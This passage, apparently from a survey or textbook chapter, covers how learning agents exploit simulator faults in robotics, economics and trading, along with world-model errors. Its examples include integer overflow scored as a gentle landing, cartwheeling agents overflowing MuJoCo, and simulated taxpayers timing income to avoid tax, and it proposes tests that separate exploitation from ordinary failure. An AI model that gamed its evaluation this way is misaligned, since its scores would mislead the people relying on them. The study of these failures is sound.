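The headline result compares different policies, in the first and last rows, with the small network falling from 83.6% to 31.7% and the pre-trained one from 90.5% to 81.7%. The second row shows how the same policy performs when the walls stop being slippery, and the two networks lose about the same amount, 29 and 31 percentage points. Pre-training didn't stop the agent from relying on sliding, but it helped the agent learn to manage without sliding when it had to.

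More oddly, the small network did better in the realistic world, which has no sliding, after training with sliding (54.6%) than after training without it (31.7%). Monaci and colleagues traced part of this to perception. When they attached the visual part of the sliding-trained network to a new decision-making part and trained the whole agent without sliding, it succeeded in 38.5% of episodes, compared with 31.7% for the agent trained entirely without sliding. When they transferred the decision-making part instead and trained a new visual part, success never rose above 6.1%.

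They also tested vision separately. They froze each visual network and trained a small add-on to estimate, from the network's output, where the goal photograph was taken relative to the current view. The estimate was within 2 metres and 20 degrees for 41.6% of image pairs with the network that had learned under sliding, and for 31.9% with the one that had learned without it. Learning under sliding therefore gave better results on this test, although the paper's introduction describes the effect of unrealistic motion on perception as negative.

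Their explanation is that an agent that can't slide keeps getting stuck early in training, so it seldom reaches the last few metres before the goal and gets little practice at comparing what it sees with the photograph. The failures fit this explanation. The agent trained without sliding mostly stopped too early, in the wrong place, while the agent trained with sliding mostly ran out of time in the realistic setting, usually stuck far from the goal. The second agent had learned to recognise places, but the way it had learned to move no longer worked. Further training without sliding corrected some of its movement problems without destroying its ability to recognise places. These tests used no real robot, so they show how allowing sliding affects learning but not how well either agent would do in a real building.

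### Exploits of physics engines

Researchers had been finding such behaviour for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who evolve designs or controllers in software by keeping the highest scorers of each generation and varying them. This method differs from reinforcement learning, but it can also exploit a simulator's errors.

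Several of the exploits come from the way a physics engine divides time into steps. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which assumes that a body keeps its current velocity throughout each time step. The resulting error is small for slow movements but grows quickly for fast ones. For a part vibrating like a weight on a spring, each Euler step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the vibration's angular frequency, so a part that vibrates twice as fast gains about four times as much energy per step. Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. His jumping creatures exploited a separate fault in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two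 body parts together in a certain way.

Nick Cheney's simulated soft robots exploited a flaw in how the simulator combined time steps and collisions. To save computing time, the simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed them out, as happens to the overlapping bodies in the invented puck example. These pushes, which required no work from the robots, made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team fixed the fault by setting a minimum body size, changing the rule for time steps and adding damping at the ground.

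In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The controllers had produced a braking force that would have snapped a real cable and killed the pilot, but the force was too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the program scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

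Zhang, Rajan and colleagues later used automatic search to tune the settings of an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it (*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They tested it on HalfCheetah, a two-legged figure, simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, that earns reward for running fast. Some tuned agents stopped running and cartwheeled instead, gaining speed with each turn until MuJoCo's numbers overflowed. The five best averaged around 50,000 points, while agents that only ran typically scored about 10,000. The researchers' blog post, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), reproduces a warning from MuJoCo's log that the simulation had become unstable after some 40 seconds. A variant of the search that sent stumbling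 agents back to an earlier version never discovered the cartwheel, because the cartwheel begins as a fall. The error was in MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world, rather than in the planner's learned model.

Nobody intended Sims's creatures, Cheney's robots or the HalfCheetah for hardware. Feldt was working on a real engineering problem, but his controllers also existed only in simulation. These cases therefore show that search finds faults in physics engines, but they are weak evidence of how often a policy meant for a real robot depends on such a fault. Another of Sims's results, tall creatures that "walked" by toppling over, is better classed as a faulty reward, although Kadian and colleagues cite it as an example of exploiting a simulator's imperfections. Sims had rewarded average speed over ten seconds, and tall things fall over in reality too.

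Nathan Lambert, who worked on the HalfCheetah study, points out in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* that the difference between simulation and reality also protects people from the worst exploits, since they stop working outside the simulator. He expects this protection to be weaker when agents act on software, because the environment they exploit may be the real one.

### How an optimal grasp or gait fails

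Most errors in a robot simulator are subtler than a force that drops to zero. They come from simulated motors and contacts that work slightly better than real ones. These errors cause failures on real robots because optimised movements tend to be right at the limit of what the simulator allows.

A robot trained in simulation can learn a grip that is too weak for the real object. Two fingers hold an object if 2μF is at least its weight, where F is the force of each finger and μ is the friction coefficient. Suppose the object weighs 0.5 kg, the simulator has μ = 0.6, and the reward includes a small penalty for effort. The best policy squeezes with about 4.1 newtons, just enough to hold the object. If the real coefficient is 0.5, the same squeeze holds only 0.42 kg, and the object slips. A policy that squeezed twice as hard would have kept its grip, but it would have scored lower in the simulator.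 Errors in simulating contacts and motors can also cause slips. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators check contacts on simplified shapes at separate moments in time, so the real fingers may have less surface to hold than the policy learned to expect. And if the real motors build up force more slowly than the simulated ones, the arm starts to lift before the grip is firm.

Delay causes similar trouble for a walking robot. The policy computes a command from the robot's state at one moment, but the state has changed by the time the motors carry it out. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) estimates this delay at 7.5 milliseconds for ANYmal, a 53 kg four-legged robot. At its top speed, a joint turns nearly 4 degrees in that time, enough to move the foot of a fully stretched leg by 4 cm. The foot then meets the ground at a slightly different time and angle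 than in the simulator, so the ground pushes back at the wrong moment and the body tips a little. The policy's correction is also late, and if each correction overshoots, the wobble grows with every step. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls such changes in the timing and size of contact forces a primary reason why gaits that look stable in simulation fail on hardware.

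Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal policies with identical rewards in three simulators that modelled the motors differently. Two of the simulators had motor models based on data from real robots, and policies from both walked the real robot at about 0.85 metres a second when told to walk at 1. The policy from the third, which had no such model, could turn on the spot, but when told to walk it lost control after about three seconds and a crane caught the robot. This failure can't be attributed to delay alone, because the third simulator also left out the resistance in the joints. The researchers' estimate of that resistance implies a loss of roughly 40 newton-metres at top joint speed, nearly half the torque a joint can produce.

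A simulated motor also has too much power. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's, and only the difference between the two drives current through the coils to produce torque. The faster the joint moves, the less torque the motor can produce. A hard push also draws a large current, which makes the battery's voltage sag. If a motor is spinning at 80% of the highest speed its battery could sustain without load, a fifth of the voltage is left to produce torque. A 10% sag leaves only a tenth of the original voltage, which halves the torque at the point in the stride where the gait needs it most.

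Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, studied how simulated motor limits affect a policy for BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged sprinter. In one version of their training simulator, the motors could deliver full torque at any speed up to the maximum, so the policy learned strides that depended on torque no real motor could supply. Under real limits, the motors deliver less torque than the policy commands, so the legs push too weakly and the body pitches back and forth. That policy reached 11.0 metres a second, while one trained with realistic limits reached 12.4.

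Both of those speeds come from a second simulator with realistic motors. Tao and colleagues report hardware speeds only for their full method, with which the robot ran at 11.65 metres a second outdoors and 13.2 on a treadmill. These hardware tests confirm that the better motor model works. The exploiting policy's failure has been shown only in simulation, although the mechanism behind it is convincing.

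Other teams have seen the same shortage on real machines. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* that when they first ran their policies on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, the motors gave less torque than expected, the legs swung forward too slowly and the joints overshot. After the team fitted friction and torque limits to data from the robot, Spot ran at 5.2 metres a second under a new policy, more than three times the top speed of its standard controller. Even with the fitted motor model, ANYmal ran at about 4 metres a second in simulation but 3 in reality, because the real battery limited the current to 32 amperes. A current limit, like a voltage sag, leaves the gait short of power.

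Simulators can also underestimate what a robot can do. For a robot that combines wheels with propellers, *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) reports that the simulated servo could turn at only 2 radians per second, while the real one could reach 10. A policy trained in that simulation can't learn to depend on speeds the real servo can't reach. However, a command that drove the left and right wheels differently caused unwanted turns on the same robot, so the researchers held it at zero.

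### Exploitation or ordinary failure?

A real robot's fall can show a performance gap, but not whether the policy exploited the simulator. A policy exploits the simulator when the simulator's error raises the score of a behaviour and training favours the behaviour for that reason. In an ordinary failure to generalise, the error gives the policy no advantage, and the robot fails because training didn't include the real conditions.

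*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that a real humanoid robot, Digit, fell when its controller tried to make it walk backwards. The researchers wanted to correct the simulator with data from the hardware, but the robot never walked backwards successfully, so they had no valid examples. The corrected simulator still didn't reproduce the fall, and policies trained further in it failed in the same way. This looks like an ordinary failure, since nothing in the account suggests that the controller had benefited from a particular simulator error.

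Someone with access to the simulator can test whether a policy exploits a suspected fault by removing the fault and running the same policy again, without retraining. An exploiting policy should lose much of its score, as the sliding-trained agents did. A merely fragile policy might lose as much, however, because any change in the physics could upset it. Making the fault worse helps distinguish the two. If the motors become even more unrealistically strong and the score goes up, the policy was probably relying on the excess torque, since a fragile policy wouldn't be expected to improve. Comparing with policies that never trained with the fault, as the figures from Gibson allow, shows how much of the loss comes from the task being harder without it.

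The training record can also help detect simulator faults. If an agent touches walls more often as its reward rises, or increasingly demands torque above the real limit, training is probably rewarding the fault. Free energy, like that exploited by Sims's swimmers, can be detected by comparing the energy a body gains with the energy its motors and gravity have supplied. Any excess comes from an error in the simulator.

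Strictly, exploitation also requires a second policy that scores lower in the simulator but higher in the real world. Monaci and colleagues come close to providing one, if their realistic setting stands in for the real world. In that setting, the pre-trained agent that learned without sliding scored 81.7%, compared with 59.5% for the one that learned with it. With sliding switched on, the first agent seems likely to score below the second's 90.5%, as exploitation would require, but the paper doesn't report that result.

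By this standard, ANYmal's sprint was not clearly exploitation. The simulator overestimated the gait's speed by a metre per second, but the gait was still the fastest recorded on an ANYmal, and no one has shown that a policy with a lower simulated score would have run faster on the real battery. The policy that fell after three seconds is harder to classify. It may have learned to rely on joints that moved without resistance, or it may just have had no practice with joints that resist. Adding the resistance and the delay back to the simulator one at a time would show which missing effect makes the policy fall. Deciding whether this was exploitation would still require checking what the policy had gained from that effect's absence.

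## What do agents learn from simulated economies and markets?

In an economy, much of an agent's environment consists of other people, who adjust to what a government, an employer or a trader does. The friction of a real table, by contrast, doesn't depend on how a robot pushes the puck. An economic simulator that has been accurate for years can therefore become wrong because someone adopts the policy that looked best in it. Economists were arguing about this problem long before anyone trained neural networks in simulated markets.

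### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s economists routinely fitted large models to past data and used them to compare government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that such simulations could provide "no useful information as to the actual consequences of alternative economic policies". The models he criticised had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government controls, ε is a random shock and θ is a list of numbers estimated from data. This is a transition model with x as the action. To compare two policies, an economist ran the model with two different paths for x and the same θ. But θ summarises how people behave, such as how much of an extra dollar they spend or how quickly firms raise prices. These habits depend on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy can change θ.

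An invented example shows the consequences. Inflation has stayed close to 2% for years, and a model fitted to those years says that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

with everything in per cent. A planner who wants unemployment of 3% therefore picks inflation of 8%. Suppose, though, that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so that the true relationship is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

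As long as everyone expects 2% inflation, the two equations are identical, so data from those years can't be used to distinguish them. In the first year of the new policy, people still expect 2%, and unemployment falls to 3% as the model predicted. If people then close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, unemployment rises to 4.5%, 5.25% and 5.6% over the next three years. Once they expect 8%, unemployment is back at 6% and inflation is still 8%.

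Suppose the planner scores each outcome by adding unemployment to a quarter of inflation, with lower scores better. Staying at 2% inflation scores 6.5 in both the model and the world. Moving to 8% scores 5 in the model but 8 in the world, once people have come to expect higher inflation. The model ranks the two policies in the wrong order, so this is a case of model exploitation. A search algorithm would go further than the planner did and choose 14% inflation, where the fitted equation predicts zero unemployment and the model's score is 3.5.

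Lucas also explained why surprise inflation might raise output. Producers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price rises unexpectedly, they have to guess how much of the rise reflects demand for their goods rather than inflation, and they produce more only in response to the part they attribute to demand. If the two sources vary equally, producers attribute half of a surprise to demand. If the variance of the general price level then triples, they attribute only a quarter to demand, and their response halves. A government that keeps trying to raise output through surprise inflation therefore weakens the effect by making the price level more variable.

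Lucas compared the economy's true behaviour before a policy change with its true behaviour afterwards, so even a perfect model of the first period could fail in the second. That model would have no reality gap when measured on data from the old policy. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead, and suggested this was because forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors, which let them follow changes in behaviour as they happened. A long simulation of an untried policy can't be corrected this way, because there are no recent errors to use.

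The errors can be large and can go in either direction. Economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for buying equipment on the assumption that firms would see it as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to disappear has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would raise firms' desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. (He added that more realistic delays in investment would probably lower this figure somewhat.)

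His remedy was to treat a policy as a rule that people know about, and to estimate how θ varies with the rule. He thought the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions were beyond any conceivable model. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* describes a way to keep the existing models while letting people's expectations respond to policy, and applies it to two models of the US economy. In the inflation example, this would mean adding expected inflation to the state. The transition model would then be stable again, but only if the economist also got right how people form their expectations. (Businesses have the same difficulty. A retailer's demand model may fail once customers learn to wait for discounts, and a later section covers how to recalibrate one.)

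### The AI Economist

Reinforcement learning seems to suit Lucas's remedy, because simulated people can learn new habits whenever the policy changes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) jointly trained a tax planner and the agents it taxed. Its simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid on which four or ten agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The agents differ in building skill. Each agent's reward rises with its coins, though more slowly as it gets richer, and falls with the labour it performs.

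The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulator shares the revenue equally among the agents. In some experiments the planner's reward was equality multiplied by productivity. In others it was an average of the agents' utilities that gave more weight to agents with low incomes.

Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because every change in taxes changes what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and at first made the planner's tax rates highly random, so the agents learned to cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. Without a head start like this, the planner could make the same mistake as the one who chose 8% inflation, by collecting reward from taxes that the agents hadn't yet learned to avoid.

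The researchers compared the learned taxes with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the income distribution and how strongly income responds to tax. In a simple economy where each person makes one decision, the formula is optimal, and the planner found almost the same rates. In Gather-Trade-Build with four agents, the learned taxes scored 8% higher than Saez's on the weighted average of utilities and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

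Saez's formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. This lowered the incomes of the least skilled agents, who sold those materials and never earned enough to pay the higher rate. A standard regression on the simulated tax records gave a value of about 0.87 for the responsiveness of income, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3.

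The agents also found ways to pay less tax. The planner had set its highest rates on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates on either side. High earners reduced their tax by alternating years of high and low income. Suppose, to simplify, that the tax is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and zero on the rest. Someone who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total. Someone who earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next has the same total income but pays only 60. This behaviour didn't appear under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income, because uneven earnings push more income into the high brackets. The planner's gains over Saez's formula already account for this avoidance, which would not appear in a model whose agents had fixed habits.

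Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the simulated people adapt along with the policy. This is a fair answer to the narrow form of the critique, in which θ stays fixed while policy changes. But the agents relearn only their behaviour. The researchers still set the agents' goals, their dislike of work and the actions available to them. An agent that cannot emigrate, hide income or retrain will never respond to a tax in those ways, however long it trains. If these assumptions are wrong, the planner optimises its policy for misspecified people, and their adaptation doesn't correct the error.

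Tilbury's review, *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy* (2022), lists four obstacles that have kept simulations of individual people out of mainstream policy work. He concludes that learning agents help with only one, the need to write behavioural rules by hand. They do not make it easier to check whether a model matches reality.

An earlier paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports an experiment that did compare the agents' behaviour with people's. Paid participants played a simplified version of the game under a tax schedule learned with AI agents. Without retraining, the schedule was competitive with Saez's on the trade-off between equality and productivity, and it did better on welfare weighted towards low earners. People produced less than the AI agents had, which the researchers attribute to slower reactions and suboptimal play. The schedule therefore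 still worked when people replaced the AI agents, but they were still gathering wood and stone on a grid, so the experiment couldn't show whether the game resembles an economy.

Zheng and colleagues modelled only rational behaviour, and they write that their results are not ready for use in real policy. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which extends their framework, carries a similar warning and describes its work as a proof of concept.

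### A firm with a labour market to itself

Giving an agent too much influence over other participants can be as misleading as giving it too little. *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) trained a single reinforcement-learning agent to run a firm in a standard model of hiring, in which many small firms compete for workers. The agent learned to hold wages down by posting very few vacancies.

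The model centres on *market tightness*, the number of vacancies per unemployed worker. In a tight market, vacancies are harder to fill and wages are higher. With parameters chosen to match Japan's labour market, the theory predicts a tightness of 0.78 and unemployment of 3.3%. The agent settled at a tightness of about 0.1 and made far more profit than a competitive firm should. A worker's output is close to 1, and under the model's wage formula, that drop in tightness cuts the wage from 0.83 to about 0.70 and raises the firm's quarterly profit from 0.17 to around 0.3.

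The fault was in the translation from theory to simulator. In the theory each firm is too small to affect the market. The simulator contained only one firm, so its vacancies were all the vacancies and its workers were all the workers. To see what difference this makes, write the firm's profit per quarter as

profit = f(L) − w·L − c·v

where L is the number of workers, f(L) their output, w the wage, v the number of vacancies and c the cost of posting one. A share λ of workers leaves each quarter, and each vacancy is filled with probability q. For the workforce to stay the same size, hires must equal departures, so q·v = λ·L. One extra vacancy per quarter therefore supports q/λ extra workers. Let B be the amount that one more worker adds to quarterly profit before hiring costs. A small firm, which takes tightness as given, should keep adding vacancies until the benefit B·q/λ equals the cost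 c, or

B = c / (q/λ)

For a firm that is the whole market, the condition becomes

B = (c + extra wages for all L workers) / (q/λ − workers lost because vacancies are harder to fill)

Both additions arise because one more vacancy changes tightness, and both raise the return the firm requires before it will hire. At the competitive benchmark, even with unemployment held fixed, the paper's formulas imply that an extra vacancy adds more than 20 times its posting cost to the wage bill, which gave the agent good reason to stop hiring.

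This is exploitation in the same sense as before. In a market with thousands of firms, one that cut its vacancies would lose workers while wages stayed where they were. (In a town with one large employer, the agent's policy might work quite well. Chen and Zhang's benchmark is an economic theory that assumes competition, and they didn't test it against the conduct of real firms.)

Chen and Zhang also identify a second bias, in how the agent weighs costs against later benefits. In the economic theory, a firm hires until

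B = (r + λ)·c / q

where r is the interest rate. The condition for a small firm above is the same except that r is missing. The ratio between the two is

(r + λ) / λ = 1 + r/λ

With r = 0.01 and λ = 0.0144 per quarter, this comes to 1.69. Chen and Zhang conclude that the agent underestimates the cost of a vacancy by that factor because it ignores the interest the money could have earned.

Their argument for this second bias is doubtful. The condition without r comes from comparing one steady state with another, which leaves out the delay between paying for a vacancy and profiting from the worker. The agent, however, maximised a discounted sum of profits, and discounting accounts for that delay. A worker who starts next quarter is worth

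B/(1+r) + B(1−λ)/(1+r)² + B(1−λ)²/(1+r)³ + … = B / (r + λ)

to the firm today. Setting q times this value equal to c gives the economic theory's condition, with r included. The agent's discount factor of 0.99 is almost exactly 1/(1+r), so an agent that optimised well would already count the full cost.

To correct the first bias, Chen and Zhang guess a value for market tightness and train the agent in a simulator where its vacancies can't change that value. They then calculate the tightness that would result if every firm followed the learned policy, use it as the next guess, and repeat until the guess and the result agree. Researchers call this a mean-field method because each agent responds to an average of the others. To correct the second bias, Chen and Zhang multiply the cost of a vacancy in the reward by 1.69.

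Tightness settled around the theoretical 0.78 with both changes. It stayed far too low with only the cost changed, and came out too high with only tightness fixed. The last result seems to support the second correction, but the effect should be small even if Chen and Zhang are right about its cause. Solving their equations with the lower cost gives a tightness of about 0.80, and applying the factor of 1.69 to an agent that already discounts correctly gives about 0.75. The agent's false power over the market therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between 0.1 and 0.78, and the remaining discrepancy may come more from how the network trained than from interest.

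### Trading against prices that don't react

Trading simulators usually make the opposite error. The simplest kind replays historical prices, which stay the same whatever the agent does. A policy that buys a tenth of all the shares traded in a day still pays the historical price, which doesn't reflect its own purchases.

On an exchange, the offers to buy and sell wait in a list called the order book. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares at $100.00 and 700 at $100.05. An order for 1,000 shares takes both offers, which raises its average price to $100.035. Other traders may notice the purchase and raise their prices, so the next order costs more. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, call the first effect direct impact and the second indirect impact. A simulator with a record of the order book can reproduce direct impact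 but not indirect impact, because the record doesn't show how other traders would have reacted to the agent's orders.

The total effect of an order on the price is its *market impact*. Studies of large orders have found that it follows a square-root law:

price change = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V the number of shares that normally trade in a day, σ the typical daily price movement and Y a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) report in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* that a complete survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange supports the law.

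Many trading simulators charge a flat fee instead, often 0.1% of the value traded. The table compares the two for a share with a daily movement of 2%, taking Y as 1.

| Order, as a share of the day's volume | Flat fee | Price change under the square-root law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.1% | 1% |

The last column gives the price change by the end of the order. The average cost per share is somewhat lower, because the first shares trade before the price has moved far. A flat fee still makes large orders much too cheap. Quadrupling an order quadruples the fee, but under the square-root law the total cost rises about eightfold, because the price change doubles and applies to four times as many shares.

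Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, measured how much the choice of trading-cost model changes what agents learn. They trained five reinforcement-learning algorithms on shares from the NASDAQ 100 index, once with a flat fee of 0.1% and once with a model of market impact. The behavior of the TD3 algorithm, with its default settings, changed most. It traded 19% of its portfolio a day under the flat fee, at a daily cost of $200,000, but only 1% under the impact model, at a daily cost of $8,000. Its total return in the test period fell only from 22% to 18%, and its returns became less volatile.

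Both results come from simulations on historical data, and each cost was calculated with the cost model the agent had trained with. The $200,000 is the flat fee on $200 million of trades, which could have cost much more in a real market. Abbade and Costa retrained the agent for each cost model, so the comparison doesn't show how the flat-fee policy would have performed if its orders had moved prices. Running that policy unchanged under the impact model would have tested for exploitation directly.

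The cost model also changed which algorithm earned the higher return. After tuning, PPO returned 34% and TD3 24% under the flat fee, but PPO returned 25% and TD3 30% under the impact model. Someone using the flat-fee simulator to choose between them would have picked PPO, which did worse under the impact model. In a separate test with borrowed money, more realistic costs turned one algorithm's heavy losses into a small gain but increased another's losses.

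The impact model has its own misspecification. Abbade and Costa describe the square-root law and include it in their software, but for these experiments they used a simpler model in which the price change grows in direct proportion to the order. If such a model matches the square-root law at one order size, it charges too little for smaller orders and too much for larger ones. An agent could learn to exploit that as well, by splitting its trades into many small pieces. (A later section discusses training against a range of possible impact models.)

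Another approach is to fill the simulator with traders who react. Cheridito and Weiss use some that place orders at random, some that respond to imbalances in the order book, and one that is trying to buy or sell a large position. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model in which the rates of new orders and cancellations depend on how many orders are already waiting. The model is fitted to two years of trading in France Télécom shares. When an agent buys everything on offer at the best price, the mid-price (halfway between the best buy and sell offers) rises by an average of 0.8 ticks, where a tick is the smallest price step the exchange allows. It then falls back by about 0.1 ticks with the next event in the book.

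Agents in both projects outperformed standard trading rules, but only inside these simulators. The Lucas critique applies to the simulators too, because their reaction rates describe how traders behaved in a market without the agent. If the agent traded in that market every day in a recognisable way, other traders could learn to anticipate its orders, and a model with fixed reaction rates would not capture this.

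### Hedging with a lucky decade

A simulator can also mislead an agent whose orders are too small to move prices, by reproducing trends in the data it was fitted to. Banks that sell options protect themselves against price movements by trading the underlying shares. In *deep hedging*, a neural network learns to make these trades in a simulated market. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Hedging* that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years. A simulator fitted to that decade generates prices that tend to rise, so an agent trained in it learns that owning shares makes money, whatever option it is supposed to hedge.

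Such an average trend, or *drift*, is very hard to estimate. If annual returns vary with a standard deviation of 16%, the average over ten years has a standard error of 16/√10, or about 5 percentage points. An observed drift of 8% a year could therefore reflect a true drift of 3% or 13%. Volatility is much easier to measure, since each day's price movement adds information about it. A market simulator can therefore reproduce risk well but average returns poorly, and a profit-seeking agent is sensitive to both.

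Buehler and colleagues show that, for one common way of modelling aversion to risk and with no trading costs, the agent's policy splits exactly into two parts:

learned trades = true hedge + bet on the drift

The second part doesn't depend on the option. If returns also follow a normal distribution, the best bet is μ/(a·σ²) shares, where μ is the expected gain per share, σ² is its variance, and a is the agent's risk aversion. Suppose a share costs $100 and the simulator gives it an expected gain of $8 a year with a standard deviation of $16. With a = 0.001, the agent buys 31 shares on top of its hedge. If the hedge needs 50 shares, the bank ends up with 81. If the true expected gain is zero, the extra 31 shares expose the bank to losses and earn nothing on average.

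Their method removes the drift by reweighting the simulated price paths. They first train an agent that can only speculate, not hedge. They then give less weight to paths on which the speculator did well and more weight to paths on which it did badly. In a market where the price goes up by $1 with probability 60% and down by $1 with probability 40%, the method multiplies the weight of the rises by 5/6 and the weight of the falls by 5/4. Each then has a weight of 50%, so speculating has no expected profit. This weighting stays closer to the original simulator, in a precise statistical sense, than any other that removes the drift. When trading is costly, the method only needs to shrink the drift until it no longer covers the cost of trading. The hedging agent then trains on the reweighted paths.

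In one test, the researchers shifted the simulated market slightly, in a direction that hurt agents relying on the drift. The ordinary agent did much worse, while the agent trained without drift did about as well as before. The researchers had chosen the shift to expose this weakness, so the test confirms that the method works as intended but doesn't show how often real markets shift that way. If shares really do rise on average, the reweighted simulator also hides a source of profit, though this is probably acceptable for a bank that wants only to hedge.

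Whether an agent speculates also depends on its reward. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) trained hedging agents in a market model fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020, without removing the drift. Each agent minimised its average loss over some share of the worst outcomes. When that share was 15% or less, the agents traded much like a standard hedge, and their positions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with its positions. Agents trained on the worst 50% or more had mostly abandoned hedging. Their positions had a correlation of −0.27 with the standard hedge, and the difference between the two strategies earned about 1.37 on average, on an option worth 3.16. All of these agents faced the same drift, but only those whose reward gave enough credit for gains tried to profit from it.

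François and colleagues suggest that removing the drift might not stop such behaviour, because the agent that considered the worst 50% was speculating in a way that didn't meet their formal definition of an arbitrage. This worry seems overstated, since the reweighting leaves no trading strategy with a positive expected gain after costs and would therefore also eliminate a bet that earned 1.37 on average. They didn't train an agent on reweighted paths, which would have settled the question.

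None of these trading and hedging studies placed orders in a live market, so they don't measure the gap between simulated and live performance. Even a bank willing to publish that measurement would find it difficult to make, because nobody can observe what prices would have done without the agent's orders. A firm could randomly assign similar orders to two policies and compare the average costs, but it would need thousands of orders to detect a difference when price impacts are a few hundredths of a per cent and daily price movements are 2%.

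## Is a learned simulator easier to exploit?

Physics engines and simulated tax systems run on rules that people wrote, and their errors are mostly mistakes or gaps in those rules. A *world model* is a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings, so nobody has to write rules for how a towel folds or a drawer sticks. World models make different kinds of errors, which agents were already exploiting in 2018.

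### Learning from recorded transitions

A recording supplies many transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Luo and colleagues explain that a model can be learned by counting when there are few enough states and actions to list. If the recordings contain a certain push ten times and the puck went left in eight of them, the model gives "left" a probability of 0.8. For a push that never occurs in the recordings, their formula spreads the probability evenly over all possible next states, which at least makes the lack of data visible.

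Camera images are too varied to count. Researchers train a network M with adjustable weights θ to minimise

average, over the recorded transitions, of ‖ s′ − M_θ(s, a) ‖²

where s′ is the recorded next state and M_θ(s, a) is the network's prediction of it. A policy can then practise without a robot. Starting from a recorded state, the policy chooses an action, the network predicts the next state, the policy chooses again from that prediction, and so on. Such a run is called a *rollout*. Often a second network supplies the reward by judging whether the predicted images show a finished task.

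The formula also shows where the model is likely to be wrong. If a situation accounts for only one transition in 10,000, the network can predict it badly with little effect on the average. A situation missing from the recordings has no effect on the average, yet the network still makes a definite prediction there. Policy training then steers the policy towards whichever of these predictions are too optimistic. Suppose a model learned from the escorting policy's data, which contains few hard strikes, and happened to predict that every hard strike stops on the target. Training in that model would produce a policy that relies on hard strikes.

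### How one-step errors compound

Each prediction in a rollout becomes the input for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 1 mm to the puck's position and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. The largest possible error after n steps is then

1 mm × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 1 mm |
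| 5 | 4.1 mm | 5 mm | 6.1 mm |
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 15.9 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1,164 mm |

A puck episode lasts 50 steps. With L = 1, the error at the end can equal the 5 cm radius of the target circle, and with L = 1.1 it can exceed a metre. These are worst cases, in which every error points the same way. If the errors were independent and random, they would partly cancel, and with L = 1 the typical total would be about 7 mm. Training reduces this cancellation because it favours actions whose errors all push the simulated puck towards the target.

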